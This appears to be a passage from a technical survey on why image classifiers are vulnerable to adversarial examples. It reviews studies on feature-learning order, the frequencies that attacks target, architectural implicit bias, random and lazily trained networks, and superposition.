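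Several other studies fit this order. Wang and Horne (2020), in *Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement*, identify a stage of training at which networks begin to rely heavily on non-robust features and become more accurate by doing so. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) found that networks first learn little more than a linear classifier could, and add nonlinear refinements later. Training on the black and white images follows the same course, from a robust brightness rule to a fragile fit of the noise. However, *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Robust Features before Non-Robust* reports that the order depends on the hyperparameters.

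*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that training can learn a misleading shortcut, or spurious feature, before the true rule. Such a feature fails when its correlation with the label breaks down, but it does not necessarily fail under tiny perturbations. For example, a background colour can be spurious and still be hard for an attacker to change.

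Li and Li's theorem and Tsilivis and Kempe's measurements conflict less than they seem to, because in both, training begins with whatever contributes most to the early gradient. In the kernel theory, that is roughly the feature with the most total energy (the sum of its squared strengths). Li and Li's weak patterns would also come first by this standard, since in their simulation the squares sum to 15 for the weak patterns and 4 for the strong one. The disagreement is about which features dominate in images. Li and Li assume that fragile patterns outweigh robust ones when added up over a whole image, but on the two simple tasks that Tsilivis and Kempe examined, the dominant features were mostly robust.

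The kernel evidence is also limited, because a one-step attack can overstate robustness and a fixed kernel leaves out the feature learning that drives Li and Li's result. Tsilivis and Kempe also tracked how the kernels of ordinary-sized convolutional networks change during training. The kernel changed faster and settled earlier under adversarial training than under ordinary training, and it concentrated more of its weight on the top 20 eigenvalues.

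Even if robust features come first, keeping them and discarding the rest may not produce a useful classifier. Tsilivis and Kempe tried this with the kernel features and could not obtain useful accuracy without losing robustness. The theory of feature averaging suggests a possible reason, since each cluster centre is a robust feature and only their sum is fragile. Wang and Horne improved robust accuracy by mixing images that contained mostly robust features into each training batch, but those images provided information about robustness that ordinary training doesn't have.

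## Do attacks target the frequencies that a network relies on?

To some extent, attacks target the frequencies that a network relies on. The frequencies in successful perturbations are statistically related to those that the network needs to classify an image, but the two sets need not overlap. Several experiments have also changed which frequencies a network is sensitive to, with little or no gain in robustness. In this section, a feature is the strength of one frequency in an image, so every image has the same list of features.

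### Frequencies of an image and frequencies of a function

The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, each with its own direction, strength, position and frequency (number of cycles across the image). Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark, while high frequencies carry edges and fine texture. The finest horizontal wave in a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide, has 16 cycles, so it alternates from one pixel to the next. Photographs have most of their energy (the sum of the squared strengths) at low frequencies.

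Spectral bias is a different idea with a similar name. In 2019, Nasim Rahaman and colleagues used the term for the tendency of networks to learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. Frequency here means how quickly the network's output changes as its input changes, not how much detail the image contains.

For example, a classifier that measures the strength of the finest wave in an image depends only on the highest image frequency, but it is a linear function, so its output varies smoothly with the input. A classifier that switches its answer each time the average brightness rises by 0.01 varies rapidly, even though it depends only on the lowest image frequency. Spectral bias therefore does not determine which image frequencies a network will use. The rest of this section is about image frequencies.

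### Sensitivity is not the same as reliance

A network can rely on one set of frequencies to classify an image and be most easily attacked through another. Suppose a linear classifier uses one low frequency and one high frequency, with weights 1 and 5. In a typical image their values are 10 and 0.1, so they contribute 10 and 0.5 to the output. The classifier would still be right without the high frequency. But the smallest l2 perturbation that reaches the decision boundary is proportional to the weights. It lowers the low frequency from 10 to 9.6 and the high frequency from 0.1 to −1.9, so 96% of the perturbation's energy is in the high frequency, which the classifier hardly needs.

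Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, measured a network's sensitivity to each frequency by taking the Fourier transform of the output's gradient with respect to the pixels. They found that networks are consistently sensitive to particular frequencies, which depend on the dataset, training method and architecture. For small l2 perturbations, the gradient is also the most damaging direction, so attacks match this sensitivity almost by definition. Separate tests are needed to determine whether attacks also match the frequencies that support correct classification.

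### Where attacks put their energy

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, showed that high frequencies are useful as well as fragile. They trained and tested ImageNet networks on images stripped of nearly everything except fine detail. The networks classified more than half of these images correctly, although a person can hardly see anything in them. An ordinary network may therefore learn to use high frequencies because they help with classification, whatever its implicit bias.

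They then added a single wave of fixed size to CIFAR-10 images and recorded the error rate for each frequency. The ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training made the network much less sensitive to high frequencies but somewhat more sensitive to the lowest ones. The waves had an l2 norm of 4, more than twice the largest possible within an l-infinity budget of 8/255, and they did not fit the waves to individual images. The test therefore measures average sensitivity to large disturbances rather than worst-case sensitivity to small ones.

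Yin and colleagues studied worst-case perturbations by computing the spectra of successful PGD attacks. When the attacks targeted the ordinary network, the perturbations' energy was spread about evenly over all frequencies, so a much larger share of it was at high frequencies than in photographs. When they targeted the adversarially trained network, the energy was concentrated at low frequencies, as it is in photographs.

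Yin and colleagues argue that removing high frequencies can't stop attacks, because an attacker can find errors at lower ones instead. This contradicts a common inference that led several groups to propose JPEG compression as a defence. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) supports Yin and colleagues' argument for networks that process both images and text. It reports that PGD attacks with a budget of 8/255 were highly effective when confined to either low or high frequencies.

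The spectrum also depends on how the attacker builds the perturbation. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) describes an attack that changes an image's compressed code in a generative model and then decodes it back into pixels. The resulting perturbations were mostly low-frequency, whereas those from attacks that change pixels directly extended to higher frequencies. The dataset matters too. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), attacks on an ordinary ImageNet transformer contained less high-frequency energy than attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Adversarial examples therefore have no single frequency profile for a theory of implicit bias to explain.

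### Frequency maps for single images

Karantzas, Besier and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robustness and Generalization of Artificial Neural Networks Through Fourier Masks*, developed a way to find the frequencies that a network needs for a particular image. They multiply each Fourier coefficient of the image by an adjustable number and convert the result back into pixels. With the network's weights frozen, they adjust these numbers to keep the loss the same while making the sum of their absolute values as small as possible. This sum is a sparsity penalty that drives unneeded numbers towards zero, and the final set of numbers is a frequency map for the image.

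Karantzas and colleagues applied the method to VGG11, a convolutional network, trained on grey versions of five ImageNet classes. The maps kept very few frequencies, and the filtered images looked like meaningless textures, yet the network classified all of them correctly. They also ran the reverse test, keeping only the frequencies that a map had removed. People could still recognise these images, but the network's accuracy fell to 54.4%. They conclude that the frequencies in the map are both sufficient and necessary for correct classification. That conclusion is too strong, because the network still classified more than half of the images correctly without those frequencies, well above the 20% or so expected from guessing.

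They then filtered the attacked images through the maps of the original images. The network had misclassified every attacked image, but after filtering it classified 58.8% of them correctly. Karantzas and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the attacks mostly rely on frequencies outside the map. Similarly, in the two-frequency classifier, removing the high frequency from the attacked image raises the output from 0 back to 9.6.

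However, the maps might also restore the right answer by supplying information about it. A linear classifier identified an image's class from its map alone with 83.9% accuracy, compared with 16.4% when the experimenters shuffled the labels. A map trained to preserve the answer "dog" may therefore push other images towards "dog". Filtering attacked images through maps from other classes would show how large this effect is.

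### Comparing the maps of clean and attacked images

Basile, Karantzas and colleagues (2023), in *Relating Implicit Bias and Adversarial Attacks through Intrinsic Dimension*, used frequency maps to test whether implicit bias determines which frequencies attacks target. For each image x, they learn a map M with entries between 0 and 1, one for each Fourier coefficient in each colour channel. The filtered image is

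x_F = Re[ F⁻¹( M ⊙ F(x) ) ]

where F is the Fourier transform, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and Re takes the real part. They choose M to minimise

loss(x_F, label) + λ · (sum of the entries of M)

with λ = 0.01, while the network's weights stay fixed.

Each image has two learned maps. The essential map is trained on the original image and its correct label, so it keeps the frequencies needed for correct classification. The adversarial map is trained on the attacked image and the wrong label that the network gives it, so it keeps the frequencies needed for the attack to succeed. The analysis includes only images that the network classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. The attacks were PGD and two methods that search for the smallest successful perturbation, all under the l-infinity norm.

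A CIFAR-10 map has 3,072 entries, and the two sets of maps may be related in a complicated way that ordinary correlation would miss. Basile and colleagues therefore use intrinsic dimension to test for a relationship. This is the smallest number of coordinates that can describe a dataset's points with little loss. A point on a spiral has two coordinates, but its distance along the curve is enough to locate it, so the spiral's intrinsic dimension is 1. If the two sets of maps are related, joining each essential map to its adversarial partner gives a dataset with a lower intrinsic dimension than joining unrelated maps would.

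The method estimates the dimension from the distances between neighbouring points. For each point, it divides the distance to the second-nearest neighbour by the distance to the nearest. In d dimensions, this ratio exceeds 2 with probability 2⁻ᵈ, which is one half on a curve but less than one in a thousand in ten dimensions. The observed ratios therefore give an estimate of d.

In *Intrinsic Dimension Correlation* (Basile, Acevedo and colleagues, 2024), an overlapping group of researchers turned this idea into a score:

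correlation = (d₁ + d₂ − d₁₂) / max(d₁, d₂)

where d₁ and d₂ are the dimensions of the two datasets and d₁₂ is the dimension of the joined one. If both datasets have dimension 20 and the joined one has dimension 28, the score is 0.6. In principle, this means that one dataset predicts 60% of the dimensions of the other.

For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, Basile and colleagues report scores from 0.60 to 0.66, while a linear measure of correlation gives only 0.25 to 0.30. The cosine similarity between an image's two maps averages about 0.49 (standard deviation 0.27). For a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the scores range from 0.56 to 0.63. Basile and colleagues conclude that a network's bias in Fourier space is closely related to the frequencies that attacks target.

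### How strong is the correlation?

The first version of the study by Basile and colleagues compared the joined maps with maps paired at random. For ResNet-20 under one of the minimal attacks, the estimated dimension was 31.65 for the true pairs and 34.98 for random pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.73 over 50 shuffles. Across three attacks and two CIFAR-10 networks, the estimated dimension was 5% to 11% lower for the true pairs, a small but statistically significant difference in every case.

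The later scores look much larger partly because they are based on comparing the joint dimension with the sum of the two separate dimensions, not with the joint dimension of random pairs. Estimates of high dimensions tend to be too low, so the joint dimension of even unrelated datasets can fall below that sum, which gives a positive score. If the first version's joint dimensions had given a score of 0.63, the formula implies that random pairs would have scored at least 0.49. This is only an illustration, because the cosine similarities show that the maps changed between versions, but it shows why a score of 0.6 needs a baseline other than zero.

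Basile, Acevedo and colleagues measured such baselines for the internal representations of ImageNet networks. Randomly paired representations scored 0.17 on average and up to 0.39. When they paired each image with another of the same class, the average was 0.62, about the same as for the frequency maps. The score can also be too low. Two synthetic datasets scored only 0.67 even though one fully determined the other, so the score is better for detecting a relationship than for measuring its strength.

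The same-class baseline matters because frequency maps contain information about the class, as Karantzas and colleagues showed. Class may explain less of the correlation on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, than on ImageNet, which has 1,000. Shuffling the maps only within each class would settle how much it explains, but the shuffles in the first version ignored class.

Even within a class, both maps come from nearly the same image. If an image has little energy at some frequency, keeping that frequency barely affects the output, so the sparsity penalty removes it from both maps. An image with strong vertical stripes may therefore produce two similar maps for reasons that have little to do with the attack. The adversarial map also describes the whole attacked image, not just the perturbation, so some of its frequencies may come from the original image.

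A better control would compare the essential map from one network with the adversarial map from another, using the same image. If the correlation were as strong as it is between maps from the same network, it would come mostly from the image or from weaknesses that networks share. Experimenters could also replace the adversarial perturbation with random noise of the same size, keep the correct label, and learn maps for the resulting image. This would show how closely two maps agree when there is no attack.

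The way the maps are learned could also create a correlation between them and the attacks. An attack changes an image to raise one class's score, and learning a map does much the same by weakening selected frequencies. Both use the gradients of the same network. The texture-like images that Karantzas and colleagues obtained suggest that their maps preserved patterns that the network responds to but people don't, and attacks exploit such patterns too.

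### Correlated maps need not overlap

The correlation score also doesn't show whether attacks use the same frequencies as correct classification. Suppose every adversarial map kept exactly the frequencies that the essential map removed. Each map would determine the other, so the ideal score would be 1, even though the attacks used none of the essential frequencies. So Basile and colleagues can find a strong correlation while Karantzas and colleagues conclude that attacks mostly use frequencies outside the essential map.

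Cosine similarity is more informative about overlap, because it is 0 when two maps with no negative entries share no frequencies and 1 when they are proportional. The average of about 0.49 and the large spread suggest that the maps partly overlap on CIFAR-10, to a degree that varies widely between images. But two unrelated maps would also have a positive cosine if both favoured the frequencies common in photographs, so this figure, too, needs a baseline from random pairs.

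The evidence from larger images was initially inconsistent. In the first version, tests on an Imagenette network gave weak evidence of a relationship for two attacks (p-values near 0.03). For PGD, the estimated dimension was higher for true pairs than for random ones (81.8 against 77.3), the opposite of the prediction. Basile and colleagues considered the PGD result unreliable because the number of examples needed for an accurate estimate grows almost exponentially with the dimension. The later scores are more consistent, but high dimensions remain a weakness of the method.

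### Does filtering stop the attack?

Basile and colleagues also tested frequency filtering as a defence. Filtering raised accuracy under PGD from 0.00 to 0.54 but lowered accuracy on clean images from 0.92 to 0.74. This confirms that many of these attacks depend on frequencies that the network can lose and still classify most clean images correctly.

This result doesn't show that the filtered network is robust, because the attacker did not know about the filter. Filtering is a linear operation, so PGD can calculate gradients through it as easily as through another layer. An attacker who did this would put the perturbation into the frequencies that the filter keeps. JPEG compression failed as a defence for a similar reason. Comparing the filter with an ordinary blur that lowers clean accuracy by the same amount would help check whether the learned choice of frequencies matters.

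### Is reliance on frequencies an implicit bias?

The maps show which frequencies a trained network needs, but not why training produced that network. Basile and colleagues treat the essential frequencies as one aspect of implicit bias, but those frequencies could equally reflect the data. Yin and colleagues showed that fine detail helps classify photographs, and Krishnamachari and colleagues found that a network's sensitivity depends on its dataset.

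Image-forgery detectors are an extreme example. *Frequency Bias Matters* (2025) argues that they are sensitive to high-frequency changes because real and generated training images differ at those frequencies in ways that are easy to detect but unstable. Removing those differences from the images should make retrained detectors depend less on high frequencies. If so, much of the frequency preference comes from the data, although detectors still learn to use the easiest clue during training.

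Karantzas and colleagues varied the training while keeping the architecture fixed. They learned one map for the whole validation set, and applying it hardly changed the ordinary network's accuracy (89.2% with the map, 89.6% without). Adversarial training shifted the map towards low frequencies, though more in some directions than in others. Training on randomly resized images did too, while training on rotated images shifted it towards high frequencies. Training can therefore change which frequencies a network relies on, but these experiments don't isolate implicit bias, because each change in training also altered the training examples.

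### Small convolution kernels and high frequencies

Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, did this by training different architectures on the same images. A convolutional layer applies the same grid of weights, called a kernel, at every position in the image. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that linear convolutional networks with image-sized kernels are biased towards few frequencies, but this bias doesn't determine whether those frequencies are high or low. Ortega Caro and colleagues proposed that small kernels push the solution towards high frequencies.

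They explain this with the Fourier uncertainty principle, by which a pattern confined to a few pixels can't also be confined to a few frequencies. So a 3-by-3 kernel, unlike an image-sized one, can't select only the lowest frequencies. They argue that a network built from small kernels must therefore have more of its sensitivity at high frequencies, and that attacks then target those frequencies more.

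This argument explains why the frequencies spread out, but not why training should favour the high ones. A kernel that averages three neighbouring pixels still responds most strongly to low frequencies, with about 92% of its energy in the lower half of the range. The preprint's proof for several layers also has a gap. It requires that adding a layer never increases the share of energy at low frequencies, but two such kernels in a row raise that share to 99%. The case for the mechanism therefore depends on the experiments.

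The journal version, *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2024), compares networks with different kernel sizes on five datasets. It measures the frequency below which half of a perturbation's energy lies. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the SVHN house numbers, this frequency was higher for networks with small kernels than for those with image-sized ones. The pattern differed on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), which have little useful high-frequency content. In linear networks trained on grey CIFAR-10 images, the share of high-frequency energy in the weights fell steadily as the kernels grew from 3 pixels to 32, and the effect was stronger with three hidden layers than with one.

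Caro and colleagues also trained "locally connected" networks, which have equally small kernels but learn separate weights for each position. Attacks on these networks differed clearly from those on convolutional networks and had less high-frequency energy. The bias therefore seems to require both small kernels and shared weights.

In a further experiment, Caro and colleagues tested which features networks learn when several are available. They added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 training and test image, using a different pattern for each class and confining the patterns to low, medium or high frequencies. The table gives the test accuracy of linear networks with three hidden layers.

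| Type of layer | No added pattern | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-sized kernels, shared weights | 40.1% | 100.0% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Small kernels, shared weights | 42.5% | 100.0% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
| Small kernels, separate weights | 42.2% | 100.0% | 47.4% | 54.7% |

In principle, all these networks can compute the same linear functions, because each hidden layer can pass the image on unchanged to a final, fully connected layer. The data within each column are also the same, so the large differences must come from the function each network learns in training. This is direct evidence that architecture creates an implicit bias towards some frequencies. The columns are not comparable with one another because, according to the preprint, the experimenters used a much stronger pattern at low frequencies than at high ones.

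The link between these learned weights and the attacks is weaker. Ortega Caro and colleagues compared their spectra in linear networks and found rank correlations of only 0.24 to 0.35, although the spectra would match if attacks simply followed the weights. For nonlinear networks, using the gradient in place of the weights, the correlations were 0.28 to 0.50. They suggest that an attack needs only some of the available features. The choice of norm may also contribute, because the worst l-infinity perturbation depends only on the signs of the weights, which mixes frequencies.

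They also tracked how attacks on a ResNet-18 changed during training. The perturbations were large and mostly low-frequency at first, then became smaller and contained more high frequencies. This agrees with Tsilivis and Kempe's finding that wide networks learn robust features before fragile ones. A plausible reason is that photographs have more energy at low frequencies, so those frequencies contribute more to the early gradients.

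### Vision transformers are still vulnerable

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and use few convolutions. In Ortega Caro and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, attacks on them had more low-frequency energy than attacks on a ResNet-18 whose training stopped at a similar accuracy, about 80%. The first layer of a transformer applies the same weights to every patch, which makes it a kind of convolution. When they gave each patch its own weights instead, the attacks shifted further towards low frequencies. Among the pretrained ImageNet networks in the journal version, attacks on convolutional networks again had the highest frequencies, and attacks on transformers with large patches had the lowest. Those networks also differed in other ways, so the CIFAR-10 comparison is the better test.

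Architecture changed which frequencies the attack used, but none of the architectures made the networks robust. In the preprint, PGD with an l-infinity budget of 8/255 succeeded on 99.7% to 100% of images for all 18 architectures, including the transformers and the locally connected networks. Because the attack succeeded almost every time, the test can't rule out differences in robustness at smaller budgets. Comparing the smallest perturbation that fools each network would be more informative.

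This result only partly supports the hypothesis. With the data fixed, the architecture's implicit bias influences which frequencies a network learns and how it can be attacked. But a bias towards high frequencies can't be the main cause of adversarial vulnerability if networks with much less of that bias are just as easy to fool at the standard perturbation budget.

### Changing the frequencies directly

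Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) warn about correlations between frequencies and robustness in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. They studied networks that earlier researchers had made more robust by training them to match brain activity in people looking at the same images. For each network, they measured how much of the energy in successful attacks fell in each frequency band. They call this the network's reliance, though it is closer to what this section calls sensitivity.

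Across these networks and their controls, the share of attack energy between 28 and 56 cycles per image had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the gain in robustness. Earlier research had identified this band as critical for human object recognition. The correlation was 0.87 for frequencies below 3.5 cycles and −0.81 for those between 56 and 112. On their own, these figures would suggest that the networks were robust because they had come to rely less on fine detail.

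Shao and colleagues then trained new networks to use particular frequency bands. They replaced 30% or 50% of the training images with versions in which they had scrambled the positions of all waves outside the chosen band. This kept the strength of each wave but destroyed the information in how the waves were arranged. Attacks confirmed that the new networks had become more sensitive to the chosen bands.

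Emphasising the 28-to-56-cycle band made the networks less robust, and using more of the altered images reduced robustness further. Emphasising low frequencies helped only slightly in some versions, even though these networks' frequency profiles had changed much more than those of the brain-guided networks. When Shao and colleagues scrambled one band at a time, scrambling the lowest frequencies reduced robustness more than scrambling the 28-to-56-cycle band.

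They also trained networks to emphasise both the lowest frequencies and the 28-to-56-cycle band. Of all the new networks, these had the frequency profile most like that of the brain-guided ones, but they were less robust than networks with ordinary training.

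## Could adversarial examples arise without such a bias?

Adversarial examples can arise without any training, because small perturbations flip the output of most networks with random weights. They could also come from starting weights that training never changes, from limits that apply to every training method, or from networks that represent more features than they have dimensions. Some of these explanations compete with the implicit-bias hypothesis, while others describe a different bias or depend on one.

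### Networks with random weights

The argument is simplest for a linear classifier. Suppose an input x has d coordinates of size about 1, so its length is about √d, and each weight is an independent Gaussian with variance 1/d. The terms of w·x mostly cancel, so the output is typically about 1 in size. The length of w is also about 1, so the robust radius |w·x|/‖w‖ is typically about 1, however large d is. An input with as many coordinates as a CIFAR-10 image would have length about 55, and a perturbation about 2% as long would typically flip the output's sign.

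The same argument works for a nonlinear network if its gradient barely changes over that distance. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proved that small perturbations of this kind exist for random ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proved that one gradient step finds them in wide random two-layer networks. With smooth units, the output and its gradient are both about 1 in size, while the gradient changes by only about 1/√d per unit of distance, so the network is almost linear over the distance an attacker needs to move the input.

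Two more papers showed that the result does not depend much on the architecture. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended it to deeper networks with a fixed number of layers. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the limit on width and allowed a broad class of activation functions. Extremely deep random networks are an exception. Bartlett and colleagues proved that if the depth grows fast enough with the input dimension, the output is nearly constant, so perturbing the input barely affects it.

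Universal perturbations don't require training either. Bubeck and colleagues showed that an attacker can fool a wide random ReLU network by moving the input along the sum of the hidden units' weight vectors, each multiplied by the sign of its output weight. This direction is the same for every input.

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) makes the obvious reply that trained weights are not random. Training can greatly increase the output relative to its gradient. In the earlier example with 100 clusters in 10,000 dimensions, a random linear classifier has a typical radius of about 1, the averaged classifier has a radius of 10, and the hand-built network withstands any perturbation shorter than 50. Random weights explain the radius at the start of training, but not why training stops at 10 when 50 is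 possible.

Random weights also fail to explain why attacks transfer. In high dimensions, two independent random directions are almost at right angles, so a perturbation that flips one random network's prediction hardly affects another's. But in Nakkiran's experiment, about half of ordinary l-infinity attacks transferred to a newly trained network. Randomness better explains attacks that work on only one network, like many of the smallest ones Crawford and colleagues found.

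### Training that barely moves the weights

The reply is weaker for networks whose weights stay close to their starting values. The kernel theory that Tsilivis and Kempe used assumes this condition, known as lazy training. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, studied two-layer ReLU networks with m hidden units and d-dimensional inputs of length 1. They proved that if every unit's weight vector stays within a constant times 1/√m of its starting value, a single gradient step of length about 1/√d very probably flips the output on any given input. The proof requires m to be between about d^2.4 and an exponential function of d^0.24.

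This theorem covers every network in that small region of weight space, however it was trained, so even adversarial training can't find a robust network there. Wang and colleagues tested this by adversarially training networks to tell 0 from 1 in MNIST while limiting how far each unit's weights could move. With 784 pixels and l2 perturbations of 0.2, robust accuracy fell quickly to zero when the limit was below about 25/√m, where m is the number of hidden units. Slightly above that threshold, training produced networks that withstood all the PGD attacks. For 1,000 hidden units, the threshold is 0.79, while a unit's starting weight vector has length 28, so changing the weights by about 3% was enough to make the network robust to these attacks.

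Lazy training is only partly an alternative to the implicit-bias hypothesis. No robust network exists in the region around the starting weights, so a fragile result there doesn't require a bias against robust networks. But robust networks exist just outside that region, and ordinary training can stop before reaching them because it already fits the data, which is a bias towards solutions near the starting point. This bias can't be the whole explanation, because in Li and colleagues' proof of feature averaging, the network starts with tiny weights that training changes completely, and it still ends up fragile.

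### Directions that the data never use

Training can leave some starting weights unchanged even when it changes the rest of the network a great deal, as in Min and Vidal's pReLU network with large starting weights. Melamed and colleagues studied two-layer ReLU networks with fixed output weights, trained on inputs that all lie in a flat subspace. Each gradient step changes a hidden unit's weight vector only by adding a combination of training inputs, so the part of the vector perpendicular to the subspace never changes.

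An attacker can use these leftover weights. Suppose the data leave ℓ of the d input dimensions unused. Melamed and colleagues proved that, with standard random starting weights, a perturbation perpendicular to all the data very probably flips the network's answer at an input x. Its length is at most

8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/k) · √(d/ℓ)

where N(x) is the output, m is the number of hidden units, and k is the number of active units that count against the current answer. The direction is the same for every input. If ℓ/d and k/m stay fixed as d grows, the bound is proportional to the output. Training with the logistic loss keeps that output small on the examples closest to the margin, compared with an input length of √d. The proof requires many more unused dimensions than hidden units.

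Smaller starting weights proportionally reduce the network's sensitivity in the unused directions. A penalty on the squared weights also helps, because it shrinks the leftover weights at every step and fitting the data never increases them. Melamed and colleagues shrank the first layer's starting weights in three-layer networks trained on MNIST images reduced to 32 dimensions. Attacks that could use the unused directions then needed larger perturbations, while attacks confined to the data's subspace were almost unaffected. Leftover weights therefore caused part of the vulnerability, but the rest needs another explanation, such as feature averaging.

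Training leaves unused weights at their initial values, which is also an implicit bias because many other values would fit the data equally well. But this bias conflicts with the tendency towards a wide parameter-space margin. At a KKT point, every hidden weight vector is a combination of training inputs, so it has no component outside their subspace. The component left over from initialization should matter less as training continues and the other weights grow, whereas feature averaging persists in the limit.

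Weights left over from initialization are probably not the main reason image classifiers are fragile. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 directions contain 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10 images, but the images also vary in the other directions, so training still changes the weights there. Weight penalties, which are common, also shrink unused weights. At a constant learning rate of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.0005, an unused weight halves about every 14,000 steps, and a typical CIFAR-10 run of 200 epochs has about 78,000 steps. Image classifiers trained with such penalties are usually still fragile.

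### Limits on every training method

If no robust classifier exists for some data, training can't be the cause of a classifier's adversarial examples there. Daniely and Schacham describe results by Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues and by Ali Shafahi and colleagues that rule out robust classifiers for some data. The results depend on concentration of measure, which implies that most points in a high-dimensional space lie close to the boundary of any large region. Suppose the inputs have independent Gaussian coordinates with variance 1, and a classifier assigns half of them to each class. At least 95% of inputs are then within an l2 distance of 2 from the boundary, whatever its shape and however many coordinates there are.

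The argument fails if the data occupy only a small part of the space. In the 100-cluster example, the inputs have 10,000 dimensions, but the gaps between clusters leave room for a robust boundary. Daniely and Schacham point out that people classify images without suffering from these attacks, so some robust classifier must exist. If adversarial examples were inevitable, adversarial training couldn't help, yet it helps a great deal. The argument also doesn't explain why attacks are so easy to find, as Montanari and Wu note. It may still explain part of why the best defences fall short.

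Network size can impose another limit. In 2021 Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a "law of robustness", which Melamed and colleagues summarise as showing that small networks can't fit the training data smoothly. To fit n examples with noisy labels, d input dimensions and p parameters, the network's Lipschitz constant must be at least of order √(nd/p), under certain assumptions about the data. Fitting the examples smoothly may therefore require about d times as many parameters as fitting them at all.

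Enough parameters make a smooth fit possible but don't ensure that training finds one. This law is therefore compatible with the theorem of Frei and colleagues, in which gradient flow reaches a fragile network at any width. If a network were enlarged while the data stayed fixed, the law would allow the best achievable robustness to rise, but the implicit-bias hypothesis predicts that ordinary training would fail to use much of the extra capacity.

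### How much of image space each class fills

A recent geometric explanation concerns the classifier instead of the data. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) studies the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with a probability above 0.9. If this set extends in nearly every direction, any other image is likely to be close to it. In a simplified model, the set is a randomly placed d-dimensional ellipsoid inside a D-dimensional cube. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid contains the term (D − d)/6, so it falls as d rises. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, it falls from about 500 to about 50.

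To sample the set, they started from random pixels and followed the gradient until the network was confident enough. They measured the samples' dimension by the participation ratio:

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where the λᵢ are the variances along the samples' principal directions. The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along one line and D if it is equal in all D directions.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. For CLIP, a model that matches images with text, it was above 135,000 out of 150,528, and about the same when the text was a meaningless string of letters. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the more robust ones tended to have a lower dimension and a longer distance from random noise to the set. The most robust networks still had a ratio of about 250. Their samples were recognisable as objects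 only for a few classes with especially low ratios, such as one network's deer class, at 80.

The measurement may partly reflect the fragility it is meant to explain. Random pixels vary about equally in every direction, so their participation ratio is close to the maximum. A fragile network becomes confident after a tiny change to these pixels, so the samples stay almost as random as they began. A robust network requires larger changes, which can give the samples a common structure. The ratio could therefore correlate with robustness whatever made the network fragile. A better test would be to train networks to have a lower participation ratio, without using adversarial examples, and check whether they became more robust.

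Even if the geometric explanation is right, it leaves open why training produces such large regions. Implicit bias could be the reason. In the cluster example, the averaged classifier divides the 10,000-dimensional space with one flat boundary, so each class fills half of it.

### Superposition

A network can also be fragile because its features interfere with one another. Here a feature is a direction in a layer's activations that represents some property of the input. A layer with m units can have at most m directions at right angles to one another. If it represents more than m features, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap does little harm on ordinary inputs, where few features are active at once.

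An attacker can activate many overlapping features together. Suppose 100 features each have a cosine of 0.1 with a target feature. Increasing the strength of one of them by 1 raises the target's reading by 0.1. Increasing the strength of all 100 by 0.1 raises the target's reading by 1, although the list of feature strengths changes by the same l2 length, 1, in both cases.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis tested whether superposition causes adversarial vulnerability, using small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructed them. They controlled superposition by changing how often each feature was active, since networks pack in more features when few are active together. Attacks of 10% of the input's length did more damage as superposition increased, except for a dip when the network stored features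 in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In one comparison, features overlapped twice as much on average in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one.

The evidence from image classifiers is less direct because Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in them. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activations from a few features at a time, on ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-18s. The autoencoders rebuilt the robust networks' activations more accurately, which could mean that those networks had less superposition, or that they had discarded fragile features of the kind Ilyas and colleagues described. In the last group of layers, PGD attacks raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, as the superposition explanation predicts, but any attack that creates unusual activations might do the same.

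Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give the clearest evidence that superposition can be enough to make a network fragile. In their synthetic task, each input contains separate evidence for every class, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence, so they can recalculate the correct answer after an attack. When a linear network had fewer hidden dimensions than classes, PGD found inputs that it misclassified. When it had as many hidden dimensions as classes, it learned separate directions, and 1,000 attacks at each tested size produced no adversarial examples, because any perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed the correct one.

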